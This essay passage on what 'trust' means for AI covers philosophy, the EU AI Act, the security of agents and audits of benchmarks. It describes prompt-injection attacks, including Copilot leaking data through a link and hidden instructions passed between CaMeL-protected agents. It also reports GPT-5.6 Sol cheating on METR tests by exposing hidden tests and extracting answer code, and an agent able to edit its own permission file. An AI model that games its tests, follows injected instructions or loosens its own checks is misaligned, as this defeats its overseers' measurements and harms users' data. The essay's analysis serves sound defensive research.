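The European guidelines revived an older argument in philosophy. In a 1986 essay, the moral philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting somebody from merely relying on them. Her example was Immanuel Kant, who took his walk so regularly that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had overslept one day, they might have been disappointed but not betrayed, because they relied on his habits and not on his good will towards them.

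The philosopher Mark Ryan applies this kind of distinction to AI. He gives five conditions for A to trust B to do X. The last column below compares them with the security sense of "trusted".

| Condition | Can AI meet it, according to Ryan? | Does the security sense require it? |
|---|---|---|
| A has confidence that B will do X | Yes | No |
| A believes that B is competent to do X | Yes | No |
| A is vulnerable to what B does | Yes | Yes |
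| A may feel betrayed if B fails | No | No |
| A thinks B acts from good will or from a commitment to A | No | No |

A passenger in a driverless car can be confident in it, think it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. Some theorists say this is enough for trust, which they treat as a prediction about what the trusted party will do. Ryan replies that this is reliance rather than trust, because the car has no feelings towards the passenger and nobody can hold it responsible. Another philosopher, Mark Coeckelbergh, suggests that people can have a "quasi trust" in machines that seem like social beings. Ryan considers this misplaced trust.

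Ryan worries that saying the passenger trusted the car and the car let her down leaves out the manufacturer's responsibility. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the European expert group, was not proud of the guidelines, though he thought them the best in the world on the subject, according to a commentary excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and said good, robust AI would only help an unethical company or government behave badly more effectively. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, had argued in 2018 that no one should trust AI or need to, because people can build software so that its makers remain accountable for it. Charlotte Stix, who had coordinated the expert group, worried that the phrase "trustworthy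 AI" suggests a machine with "inaccessible intentions", according to MinnaLearn's *The dimensions of trustworthy AI*, a page from an online course.

The critics object to a phrase that suggests the moral meaning of trust between people, when readers of a policy document can't tell how much of that meaning its writers intended. Their objection doesn't apply to the security sense of "trusted", which requires only vulnerability, as the table shows. It also doesn't apply to Anderson's "trustworthy", since Ryan allows that machines can be reliable.

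Defenders of the phrase reply that "reliable" leaves too much out. A recruiting program that always rejects women is reliable, but nobody would call it trustworthy. *Keep Trusting*, a philosophical defence of the notion, accepts that there is no agreement yet on what makes an AI system trustworthy, and proposes treating trust in AI and trust between people as distinct ideas with a common core. This keeps the phrase but gives it a special meaning that most readers of a government website will not know. "Reliable and fair" could convey the same thing in ordinary words.

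A better defence is based on the people around the machine. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* argues that somebody who uses a certified system does more than rely on it, because a provider has given an assurance and regulators oversee the certificate. Even Ryan could call this trust, because providers and regulators can betray people. The argument also answers researchers who, in AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, asked whether the 2018 draft meant that the AI or the people behind it should be trustworthy. But then the evidence has to be about the people, and an assurance alone is not enough, since the Ingenico card terminal came with one too.

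### Warranted trust and acceptable risk

Alon Jacovi and colleagues, in work that Tidjon and Khomh review, tie trust in an AI system to a "contract", a particular thing that the user expects it to do. They call the trust warranted if it is caused by the system's actual ability to keep the contract. In principle, one can test this by making the system worse and seeing whether people trust it less.

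Suppose a translation program comes in two versions, one right 95% of the time and the other 60%, and users accept 80% of the answers from either, whether or not a given answer is right. Out of every 100 answers from the good version, they accept

0.8 × 5 = 4 wrong ones,

and from the bad version

0.8 × 40 = 32 wrong ones.

Their trust is unwarranted in both cases because it would be the same whatever the program's quality, though it does little harm in the first. If both versions then carry a "trusted AI" badge that raises acceptance to 90%, the figures become 4.5 and 36. The badge would look like a success if the experimenter tested only whether it made people more willing to use the program. To find out whether the badge helps, the experimenter would also have to vary the program's quality and check that users of the bad version became more careful. Edelman's test of website seals is based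 on the same idea.

The European Union planned to create well-founded trust through a law, the AI Act. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) found that the Commission's 2021 proposal in effect defines trustworthiness as acceptable risk. The proposal bans uses whose risks are "unacceptable", requires the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable", and includes an assessment before sale that is meant to ensure a high level of trustworthiness.

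These are different because someone has to decide which risks are acceptable. If an agency's program for detecting welfare fraud wrongly flags 1,000 of 100,000 claimants, the agency may accept that risk because the program saves money, but the 1,000 people harmed had no say. Laux and colleagues point out that under the proposal developers would make most of the judgments about acceptability, many could choose to do without an outside auditor, and the people subject to an AI's decisions had no defined role. Citizens usually can't switch to another provider when a public service adopts AI. Dutch authorities used an algorithm to predict welfare fraud in poor neighbourhoods, and its use ended after widespread criticism.

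Laux and colleagues also doubt that the AI Act would lead people to trust AI. Studies find that people who trust an institution tend to accept the risks it manages, but their findings differ on which causes which. If trust in institutions causes acceptance, citizens must already trust the AI Act before it can increase their trust in AI. If people instead accept the risks because they like the technology, they will judge AI by how it affects them and their neighbours, and the legal paperwork will matter little.

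They prefer to treat trustworthiness as something that developers and institutions maintain over time through checks, communication and accountability, and they consider it futile to label a complex system trustworthy before it goes on sale. The Ware Report recommended periodic reinspection for similar reasons. A regulator has to decide at a specific time whether a product may be sold, so a threshold of acceptable risk is hard to avoid. But the regulator could say that the product has met the threshold without calling it trustworthy.

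The final Act kept the ambition. Under its first article, quoted in *Beyond Trustworthy AI*, the law should "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". The legislators want more people to use AI and want the AI to deserve that use. Criticism has continued since the law passed. Solaiman (2025), in *The European Union’s Artificial Intelligence Act and trust*, reports the complaint that the Act neglects the relationships on which trust in healthcare depends, such as those between patients and the people who treat them.

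### How people decide to rely on AI

Asking people whether they trust AI is difficult because trust can mean different things. *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (Inie, 2024) cites research that separates "Do you trust the machine's outputs?", which is about belief, from "Would you follow the machine's advice?", which is about reliance. Someone who is lost might follow a navigation app despite doubting it.

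In late 2023, Inie showed more than 450 people from over 30 countries eight pairs of invented AI products, such as a driverless bus and a driverless truck. For each pair, participants chose which product they would rather trust for themselves and which they thought would give its users better output, and they could explain their choices. Inie analysed about 3,000 written answers. One woman in South Africa disliked a product's data collection but thought that learning from her data would make it more accurate, a mixed view that a yes-or-no question about trust would have missed.

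The survey also gives a little evidence about wording. Inie wrote four descriptions of each product, two fairly technical and two in the style of excited news stories, and participants saw one at random. The descriptions affected how some respondents judged the products, although the imaginary products themselves were the same. This is weaker evidence than an experiment on labels would give, because she analysed what people wrote, not which product they picked, and nobody had to act on an answer. The introduction had also told participants that "trust" meant expecting more correct or more helpful output. This definition kept them talking about the same thing, but it mixed a judgment about the product's properties into a question about attitude.

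More recent evidence of how people behave at work comes from interviews. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues spoke to eighteen senior practitioners in March and April 2026, most of them in software. One, who works for a government ministry, said that 94% of the staff used generative AI daily while the ministry was still writing its policies on it. This example shows that an organisation can come to depend on AI before anyone has decided whether it should. Another said that AI wrote 22% of the production code at a company whose software plans airline crews. A third called generative AI "a genius junior engineer" whose work needs constant checking. With only eighteen interviewees, chosen for variety, the study cannot show how common any of this is, and figures on daily use do not measure how many answers go unchecked.

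A software architect who works on driver-assistance systems for cars told them that his target is a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Some arithmetic shows how much evidence such a claim needs. If failures occur at random with rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours of testing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that λ is no higher than 10⁻⁸, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5%, so

T ≥ 3 / 10⁻⁸ = 300 million hours,

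or about 34,000 years of driving without one failure. Testing a single car will not do. The engineers must combine results from many vehicles, assume that the road conditions in the tests resemble those in use, and rely on arguments about the design. The same problem, with lower targets, arises for every model that somebody calls reliable after a few thousand test questions.

Bosch and colleagues suggest matching the authority an organisation gives an AI to how well the organisation can check the results. They have not tested this idea, but it takes account of how much the organisation depends on the AI, which the official lists mostly leave out. A model that proposes code for a person to review needs less evidence behind it than the same model installing the code itself. Bosch and colleagues also note security research that treats the model as "an inherently untrusted element" and puts the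 safeguards in the software around it. "Untrusted" here means that evidence about the model is lacking. Whether the model can do damage depends on how well the surrounding software limits what it can reach.

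## 2022–2026: Language models as trusted parts of software agents

A bad answer from a language model that only answers questions does no harm until somebody acts on it. In an agent, software passes the model's output directly to tools that send email, open files or run commands, returns the results to the model, and repeats this until the task is finished. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, reports that tens of thousands of open-source projects had connected to language models or agent frameworks by mid-2023, many without basic protections.

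### An email assistant in the worst case

Suppose the payroll company gives its clerk an email assistant. The assistant runs under her account, so it can read her inbox, send messages in her name, and open every file she can, including the salary list. Each morning she asks for a summary of the new mail, some of which comes from strangers.

Whether the model is trusted depends on the harm its worst possible output could do, however good the model is. Suppose it calls the file tool to open the salary list and the mail tool to send the list to a newspaper. Even if every other part of the system does its job correctly, the list reaches people who aren't allowed to read it. The model's permissions therefore make it part of the trusted computing base (TCB), together with the mail program and the operating system, even if the vendor calls it a helper or an untrusted component.

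The answer depends on the assistant's permissions. If the assistant could not open the company's files, it could leak only what is in the clerk's mail, which would include the salary list only if somebody had emailed her a copy. The assistant cannot approve payments, so the rule about who gets paid doesn't depend on it either, but it would if a director began to approve the payment file after reading only the assistant's summary.

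An agent can leak data even without a mail tool. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software. An attacker could send the victim a message with hidden instructions. When the victim asked Copilot about the message, the instructions made it search for private data and put the data, disguised, into a harmless-looking link. Copilot needed no sending tool because the victim sent the data by clicking the link. Christodorescu and colleagues count Copilot's model as part of the trusted computing base (TCB).

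The assistant's credentials make its model trusted, and outside text gives strangers a way to make the model fail. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, use the name "Lethal Trifecta" for an agent that takes in outside text, can read secrets and can act on the outside world. The clerk's assistant does all three. An agent that never reads outside text can still delete the wrong folder by mistake, but strangers can't choose which folder it deletes.

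### Why a stranger's text can steer a model

Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads that makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. It works because the software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has fetched into one text, and the model runs the same calculation over all of it. The labels that show where the user's words begin are also part of that text, so nothing in the input proves where a sentence came from. The model can only infer from wording and position whether a sentence is an instruction, and the outsider chooses the wording.

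Bhattarai and Vu compare this with SQL injection, an old fault in websites. Databases received commands and customers' data in a single string, so a customer could type something that the database ran as a command. Programmers fixed the fault by sending the data separately from the commands. Ordinary language models have no separate channel for data.

Bhattarai and Vu also state a theorem that if a system decides from the text alone what counts as an instruction, an outsider can write text that it has a nonzero probability of treating as one. The proof is a sketch that comes close to assuming its conclusion, and it does not show how high the probability is. They conclude only that training can make these failures rarer but cannot guarantee that they never happen.

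Developers also cannot simply train models to ignore every instruction in what they read. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise a report of a software fault. The report depends on another one, so the agent reads and summarises both, as the user wanted. To use an unfamiliar tool, an agent also has to follow the tool's manual. Whether an agent should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it and how far it changes the task, and agents have no reliable way to tell who wrote it. Web browsers face a similar problem because nearly every page loads scripts from elsewhere, but a browser knows the address each script came from and confines it. Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that "any malicious instruction reaching the model may be followed."

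### Inside or outside the trusted computing base?

Researchers disagree about where the model belongs. Christodorescu and colleagues put it inside the TCB and conclude that the TCB has become probabilistic. Hardware and operating-system kernels behave predictably, so engineers can prove things about them. A model that acts as a reference monitor might refuse a forbidden request 99% of the time, which would be a good record for a spam filter. But an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would get through at least once with probability

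1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634, or 63%.

Real attackers may do better, because they can search systematically for inputs that work. Christodorescu and colleagues think provable defences may be impossible to build on such a base.

Randomness is only part of the difficulty, because even if an operator set a model to give the same output whenever it gets the same input, nobody could list the inputs on which it fails. The TCB has lost mainly assurance.

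Christodorescu and colleagues define the TCB as something an attacker cannot influence, which would exclude a model that reads email from strangers. They include Copilot's model anyway because the security of the whole system depends on it, which is what the term meant in the Orange Book. Their definition therefore describes an ideal that Copilot's TCB does not meet.

Dehghantanha's survey defines the TCB by dependence, as the components whose compromise undermines the system's security. The TCB includes the model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The same section calls the model an "untrusted code generator". The two statements are compatible because "untrusted" here means, as it did for the laptop owner's browser extension, that there is no good evidence that the component is safe. Weights and outputs also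 need different protection. Somebody who replaces the weights with a sabotaged copy controls the agent, so the operator has to guard the weights file as if it were a key. A model with intact weights can still produce a harmful command after reading a malicious email, so other software has to check its commands.

In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose an operating-system layer that checks everything entering or leaving an agent. They explicitly exclude the agent and its language model from the TCB, but acknowledge in their limitations section that the TCB still contains two language models, which the layer uses as filters. One decides which outside text reaches the agent, and the other judges whether an unclear or risky action fits what the user asked for. Zou and colleagues have not yet measured how well these filters resist attack.

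The rest of their design limits the damage a fooled filter can do. Before a tool runs, the layer lists the files and network addresses the tool may use, and the operating system blocks all others. If the salary list is not among the permitted files, the tool can't read it even if a filter is fooled. If the clerk's task needs both the salary list and email, the company depends much more on the filters.

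Other designs from 2026 treat the model as untrusted, and each depends on something else instead. *Kairos* (2026) and *Right to History* (2026) describe software that confines an agent or records what it does. *CONTINUITY* (2026) covers signed approvals that pass from one control to the next, and *PerMIT* (2026) covers the agent's long-term memory. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents a system for agents that can write their own tools.

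| Design | Main parts it trusts | A dependence that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Identity registry, local kernel, three interfaces, the operating system's enforcement | Two filters that are language models |
| *Kairos* | Isolation layer, monitor, host computer | The company that supplies the model, which must not work with the attacker |
| *Right to History* | Kernel, processor, storage | The kernel's code, which still awaits formal verification |
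| *CONTINUITY* | Policy, verifier, cryptographic keys | Anyone holding a key that can start a chain of approvals |
| *PerMIT* | Interpreter, audit log, command channel | The means of telling what the user typed from what she pasted |
| Zhang | Runtime, Python interpreter, storage, host operating system | The person who approves requests |

Like zero trust in networks, these designs move trust to other parts, most of which are easier to check than a language model. *Kairos* could even drop its assumption about the supplier if the model ran inside the isolated environment. But "trusted" in these lists mostly means "assumed to be correct". The kernel in *Right to History* is written in a programming language that rules out many memory errors, which is some evidence of correctness but much weaker than the proof behind seL4.

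### Writing the plan before reading the mail

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) builds on the programmer Simon Willison's suggestion to divide the work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. A privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never the mail, and writes a short program to carry out the request. A quarantined model reads the mail, for instance to summarise it, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before each use of a tool.

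Suppose the clerk wants to send a director a summary of the accountant's messages. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the messages, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends the result to the director. If one message contains hidden instructions to forward the salary list, only the quarantined model reads them. They may distort the summary, but they cannot add a step that opens the list, because the privileged model finished the program before either model read the messages.

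Outside text can still affect what the program does. If the program takes the recipient's address from a message, a stranger may be able to supply the address. The policies are meant for such cases. One might prevent the program from sending anything based on private data to a person who has no right to read that data.

With CaMeL, the company depends on the quarantined model only for accurate answers. The privileged model remains trusted wherever the policies leave a gap, because there it could write a program that mails the salary list to a newspaper. Strangers cannot reach it through the mail, but it can still make mistakes. *PerMIT* similarly describes its models as "isolated from the attacker, not assumed benign". Its machine-checked theorems are supposed to hold even if the models misbehave. They do not cover a model that confuses two addresses the user typed herself, an error *PerMIT*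 treats as a failure of usefulness.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions, while keeping task performance comparable. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended the benchmark to groups of agents and ran it on five models of differing capability.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
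|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | 0.2% |
| CaMeL extended across the whole group | 0.0% |

They left the security policies empty, so these figures measure only the effect of separating the plan from the data. The extended version completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest with the strongest models and tended to shrink as models became more capable, presumably because weak models find it hard to write a whole program in advance.

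Despite the 0.2% figure, Peters-Gill and colleagues built an attack that gets around protections applied to each agent separately. In their example, a coordinating agent received a request to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of the information on job applicants. It called a database agent to fetch the records, had its own quarantined model summarise them, and called a messaging agent to send the summary. All three agents used CaMeL. One database record contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

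The database agent and the coordinating agent followed their original plans, because neither planning model received the record. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent took the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model treated the stranger's instruction as part of a legitimate request. The messaging agent sent the summary to Julie and also emailed the data to the outside address.

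Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and argue that it is a general problem. Suppose somebody can ask each agent to use any of its tools and report the result. Then any group of two or more agents with at least one tool that returns outside text violates their definition of security for the whole system, even if each agent meets that definition on its own. Their remedy resembles the one for databases. The agents pass instructions and data to each other separately, and the receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions.

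Some of the evidence is limited. In another test, individually protected agents resisted an attack in all five trials. If the trials were independent, an attack that succeeds 45% of the time would still fail five times in a row about one time in twenty, since 0.55⁵ = 0.05. The design is a stronger reason to believe the result, because the text that carries the attack never reaches the model that makes the plan.

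### Fixed rules around the model

Bhattarai and Vu, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, want fixed rules to decide every action. Their Trinity architecture lets the model propose actions from a finite list, such as reading a document or sending an email. A checking program that contains no language model allows or denies each proposal, and another program carries out the allowed ones. Data also has labels, from untrusted through internal to confidential, and the checker blocks any action that would move data to a lower level, much like the "no write down" rule of the 1970s.

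Under one of their rules, if the payroll company's assistant had just read a stranger's message, the checker would not open the salary list until the clerk confirmed that she wanted it. The model might propose whatever the stranger suggested, but the wording of the proposal would have no effect on the checker.

Bhattarai and Vu prove that if the checker works correctly and every action passes through it, no output from the model can cause a forbidden action. This is close to a definition of a working checker, but it is useful because it shows where to look for evidence, in the parser that reads the proposals, the policy engine, the labels and the programs that carry out the actions. All of these are ordinary software, and they want them to be small.

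The rules themselves can also be wrong, so an agent can follow them and still leave the user unprotected. Christodorescu and colleagues describe Amp, a coding agent that could edit its own settings file, including the list of commands it could run without asking. This violated a requirement James Anderson's panel had set in 1972, that nobody be able to tamper with the monitor. Claude Code, another coding agent, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one such command.

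Bhattarai and Vu concede that designing the checker is difficult, because no program can decide in general whether an arbitrary action is safe. They also offer a calculation about agents that pass work to each other. If each one is right 94.3% of the time, a chain of n agents is right with probability

0.943ⁿ,

which is 75% for five agents, 56% for ten and 31% for twenty. With twelve agents, the chain is wrong slightly more often than it is right. The 94.3% is an example and not a measurement. The formula assumes that the agents' errors are independent and that no agent corrects another's. The calculation also applies to fixed rules as much as to any other protection. A checker can stop a chain of agents from mailing out the salary list, but it cannot make the chain's work correct.

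Trinity and *AgentKernel* are still proposals. Bhattarai and Vu set targets for Trinity, including no forbidden actions on tests with planted instructions, fewer than 5% of legitimate actions blocked, and a drop of less than 10% in completed tasks, but they report no results. *AgentKernel* has yet to be tested under realistic conditions. CaMeL and Agent libOS have both been tested, with measured results. In its main evaluation, Zhang's Agent libOS completed all 33 tasks and scored 0 out of 119 for both unauthorised effects and wrongly refused ones. Zhang says the results describe only the setup he tested, and he does not claim to eliminate prompt injection.

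### What fixed rules cannot judge

The usual reply to Bhattarai and Vu is that fixed rules cannot account for meaning. Suppose the payroll company's checker blocks any message containing text derived from the salary list. The clerk can then no longer email an employee his own payslip or tell the accountant the month's total. If the company makes an exception for totals, the total for a department with one employee still reveals that employee's salary. Whether a message reveals a salary depends on what it means to its reader, but the checker uses only labels.

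The company could leave the decision to the clerk. Bhattarai and Vu prefer this solution, which requires someone to release confidential data explicitly. It makes the clerk part of the TCB, and Zhang also includes the person who approves requests. Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that users have the expertise and patience to confirm every step. A clerk who sees forty requests a day may approve them all without reading them.

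*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) puts language models and classifiers outside the trusted computing base (TCB), because their outputs may be wrong or influenced by an attacker. But it lets some policy decisions, such as whether a document is sensitive, depend on these classifiers, with fixed software enforcing the result. If the classifier marks a confidential salary list as harmless, the fixed software will release it as designed. The classifier is therefore trusted by the worst-case test, under which a component is trusted if its failure can break the security policy. *AGATE* (2026), a design for checking agents' use of tools, similarly acknowledges that leaving most of the software around its checker out of the TCB "does not remove these dependencies."

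Some judgement stays trusted, as the reply says, but Bhattarai and Vu are right that there should be as little of it as possible. A model that answers only "Does this message reveal one person's salary?" can do much less damage than a model that holds the clerk's credentials. It also gives testers a definite question to work with.

### What evidence would make the judgement trustworthy

A proof like seL4's would be the best evidence that the fixed software is trustworthy, but somebody also has to check the policy, as the exempted command in Claude Code shows.

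The evidence for a model's judgement has to come mostly from attempts to break it. By the same arithmetic as for the driver-assistance software, a tester who wants to be 95% confident that a filter misses no more than one attack in 1,000 needs about 3,000 attempts without a miss. This holds only if the attempts resemble those of real attackers, who will look for the cases the testers left out. So the testers need to know the design, adapt their attempts to it and report how many they made. Bhattarai and Vu recommend turning every successful attack into a permanent test, which at least prevents an old fault from returning unnoticed.

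The filter should also not fail on the same inputs as the agent it protects, because a shared weakness can defeat both. Zou and colleagues argue that their filtering layers examine different features of the input, so evading one doesn't help an attacker evade the others, but they have not measured the overlap. They suggest asking whether the fixed layers would be enough if the model-based ones failed. A company can test this without staging an attack by replacing the filter with a program that approves every request and checking what the agent can then reach.

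Some safety researchers call a weaker model "trusted" because they judge it too limited to deceive. They base the label on an estimate of the model's capabilities rather than on tests of this kind.

Evidence about a model also goes out of date faster than evidence about a kernel. Zhang ties each reported number to one version of the code, and each result with a real model to that model and its settings. If the payroll company's vendor replaces the model behind the assistant, the testers have to start again, because their 3,000 attempts were on a different component.

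## 2024–2026: Benchmarks and automated graders that safety decisions rely on

If the payroll company's vendor replaces the model behind the email assistant, the company will probably check the new model's test scores before it runs 3,000 attacks of its own. AI developers also use test scores to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards it needs. If a wrong score can lead to a release that the developer's own rules forbid, the test is trusted in the security sense, regardless of how good it is.

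### From a task to a release decision

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a fixed set of 500 coding tasks. Each task is a problem that somebody reported in an open-source program, and the test environment holds the program's code from before the repair. The grader runs two sets of automatic tests. One fails until the problem is solved, and the other checks that everything else still works. A model passes a task only if its code passes every test in both sets, and its score is the share of tasks it passes.

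OpenAI uses benchmark results when it applies its Preparedness Framework, which sets capability thresholds and corresponding safeguards. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, judged that none reached High in AI self-improvement, and chose safeguards to match. An error in a task, an environment or a grader changes the score and may put it on the wrong side of a threshold.

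The security policy here is that no model is released without the safeguards its capabilities require. A score that understates those capabilities breaks the policy, while one that overstates them only leads the developer to add unnecessary safeguards. A customer choosing a coding assistant worries instead about scores that are too high, so the same faulty test can be harmless for one decision and dangerous for another.

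Developers run many tests, so one bad score need not determine a safety decision. They lose this protection if the tests share a fault or a supplier, as when one contractor, Irregular, provided test environments to four AI developers.

### What the audits found

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to repair an older benchmark. It had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), developers then routinely reported scores on it when they released models. By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures.

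OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that 82 of them (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely hard or impossible to solve. In 49 of these, the tests required details that the task did not mention. For example, one test fails any fix that lacks a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the description. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

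The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, and the audit did not examine 362 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the full benchmark. Because OpenAI chose problems that a model had trouble with, it was likely to find tests that reject good code and to miss tests that accept bad code.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen tasks or solutions in training. It had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task over 15 turns, and all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included release notes that named a parameter the hidden tests required. So the flawed tests lowered scores while contamination raised them, and which effect was larger cannot be determined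 from the score alone.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, to other developers. In July 2026 it audited SWE-bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's coding agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all 731 tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

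Scores on SWE-bench Pro mean little if 249 of its 731 tasks are broken. The best models had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Only 482 tasks would be sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes.

The two benchmarks also share a cause of failure. Both take their tasks from the history of real software projects, whose programmers wrote each test to check one particular change, often after long discussions that the task description omits. Replacing one benchmark with the other left this cause in place, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

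FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, had a similar problem. Epoch AI, a research institute, commissioned hundreds of hard problems for it, and a computer scores the answers that models submit. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released the corrected version on June 12. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, the hardest group, 19 of the 50 problems were corrected or deleted.

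| Test | What the auditors examined | What they found faulty | Share of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, those o3 did not solve consistently | 82 | At least 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 public tasks, those a filter had flagged | 200 according to agents and a researcher, 249 according to engineers | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| FrontierMath | Tiers 1–4, 350 problems | 147 | 42% |

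The correction raised FrontierMath scores across the board but left the ranking of models much the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old scores were therefore still useful for comparing models, but they underestimated how good all the models were at mathematics, which is a dangerous error when a safety threshold depends on the score. Epoch also discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so OpenAI doesn't have to trust Epoch as much as its rivals do.

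### Between 11 hours and more than 270

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon". It gives the model software tasks and compares its results with how long each task takes a skilled person. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time. In simplified form, the method assumes that the chance of completing a task of length t is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

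where h is the time horizon and b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Take b = 0.8. A model that completes half of all ten-hour tasks has a horizon of 10 hours. If it completes 80% of them, h comes to 57 hours, and at 90% it is 156. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks available, a few results can move the estimate by days.

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard agent software (METR, 2026). METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

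| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding the answer key and produces a figure far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all data for several of the most informative long tasks. All three figures also depend on METR having caught the cheating, so its cheating detection was a trusted part of the measurement too.

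METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, whose model was under test. The trend presumably draws on earlier measurements of the same kind, which are sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

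The time-horizon scale may be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

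Cheating also affects comparisons between models, because some cheat far more than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that CheatBench, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety, put the probability of cheating at 78% for Grok and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. Mantas Mazeika, a researcher at the center, warns that training may inadvertently teach models to hide cheating from monitors. METR had a similar worry. It found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, as a sign that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour, but wrote that it might become more concerned if later models seemed to behave much better.

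### Models as graders

Automatic tests work well for code, but grading an essay or a research plan requires reading it, and developers increasingly use models for this. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is led by its model Claude, and noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

Even an accurate grader can distort such an index. Suppose the true share of tasks that an AI leads is 5%, and the grader gets 90% of tasks right whether or not the AI led them. It will report

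0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14, or 14%,

nearly three times the truth, because it wrongly counts a tenth of the many tasks that people led. If humans check a sample and find the error rates, they can work back to the 5%. They have to repeat the check whenever a new model takes over the grading, or a change in the grader may look like progress in AI research.

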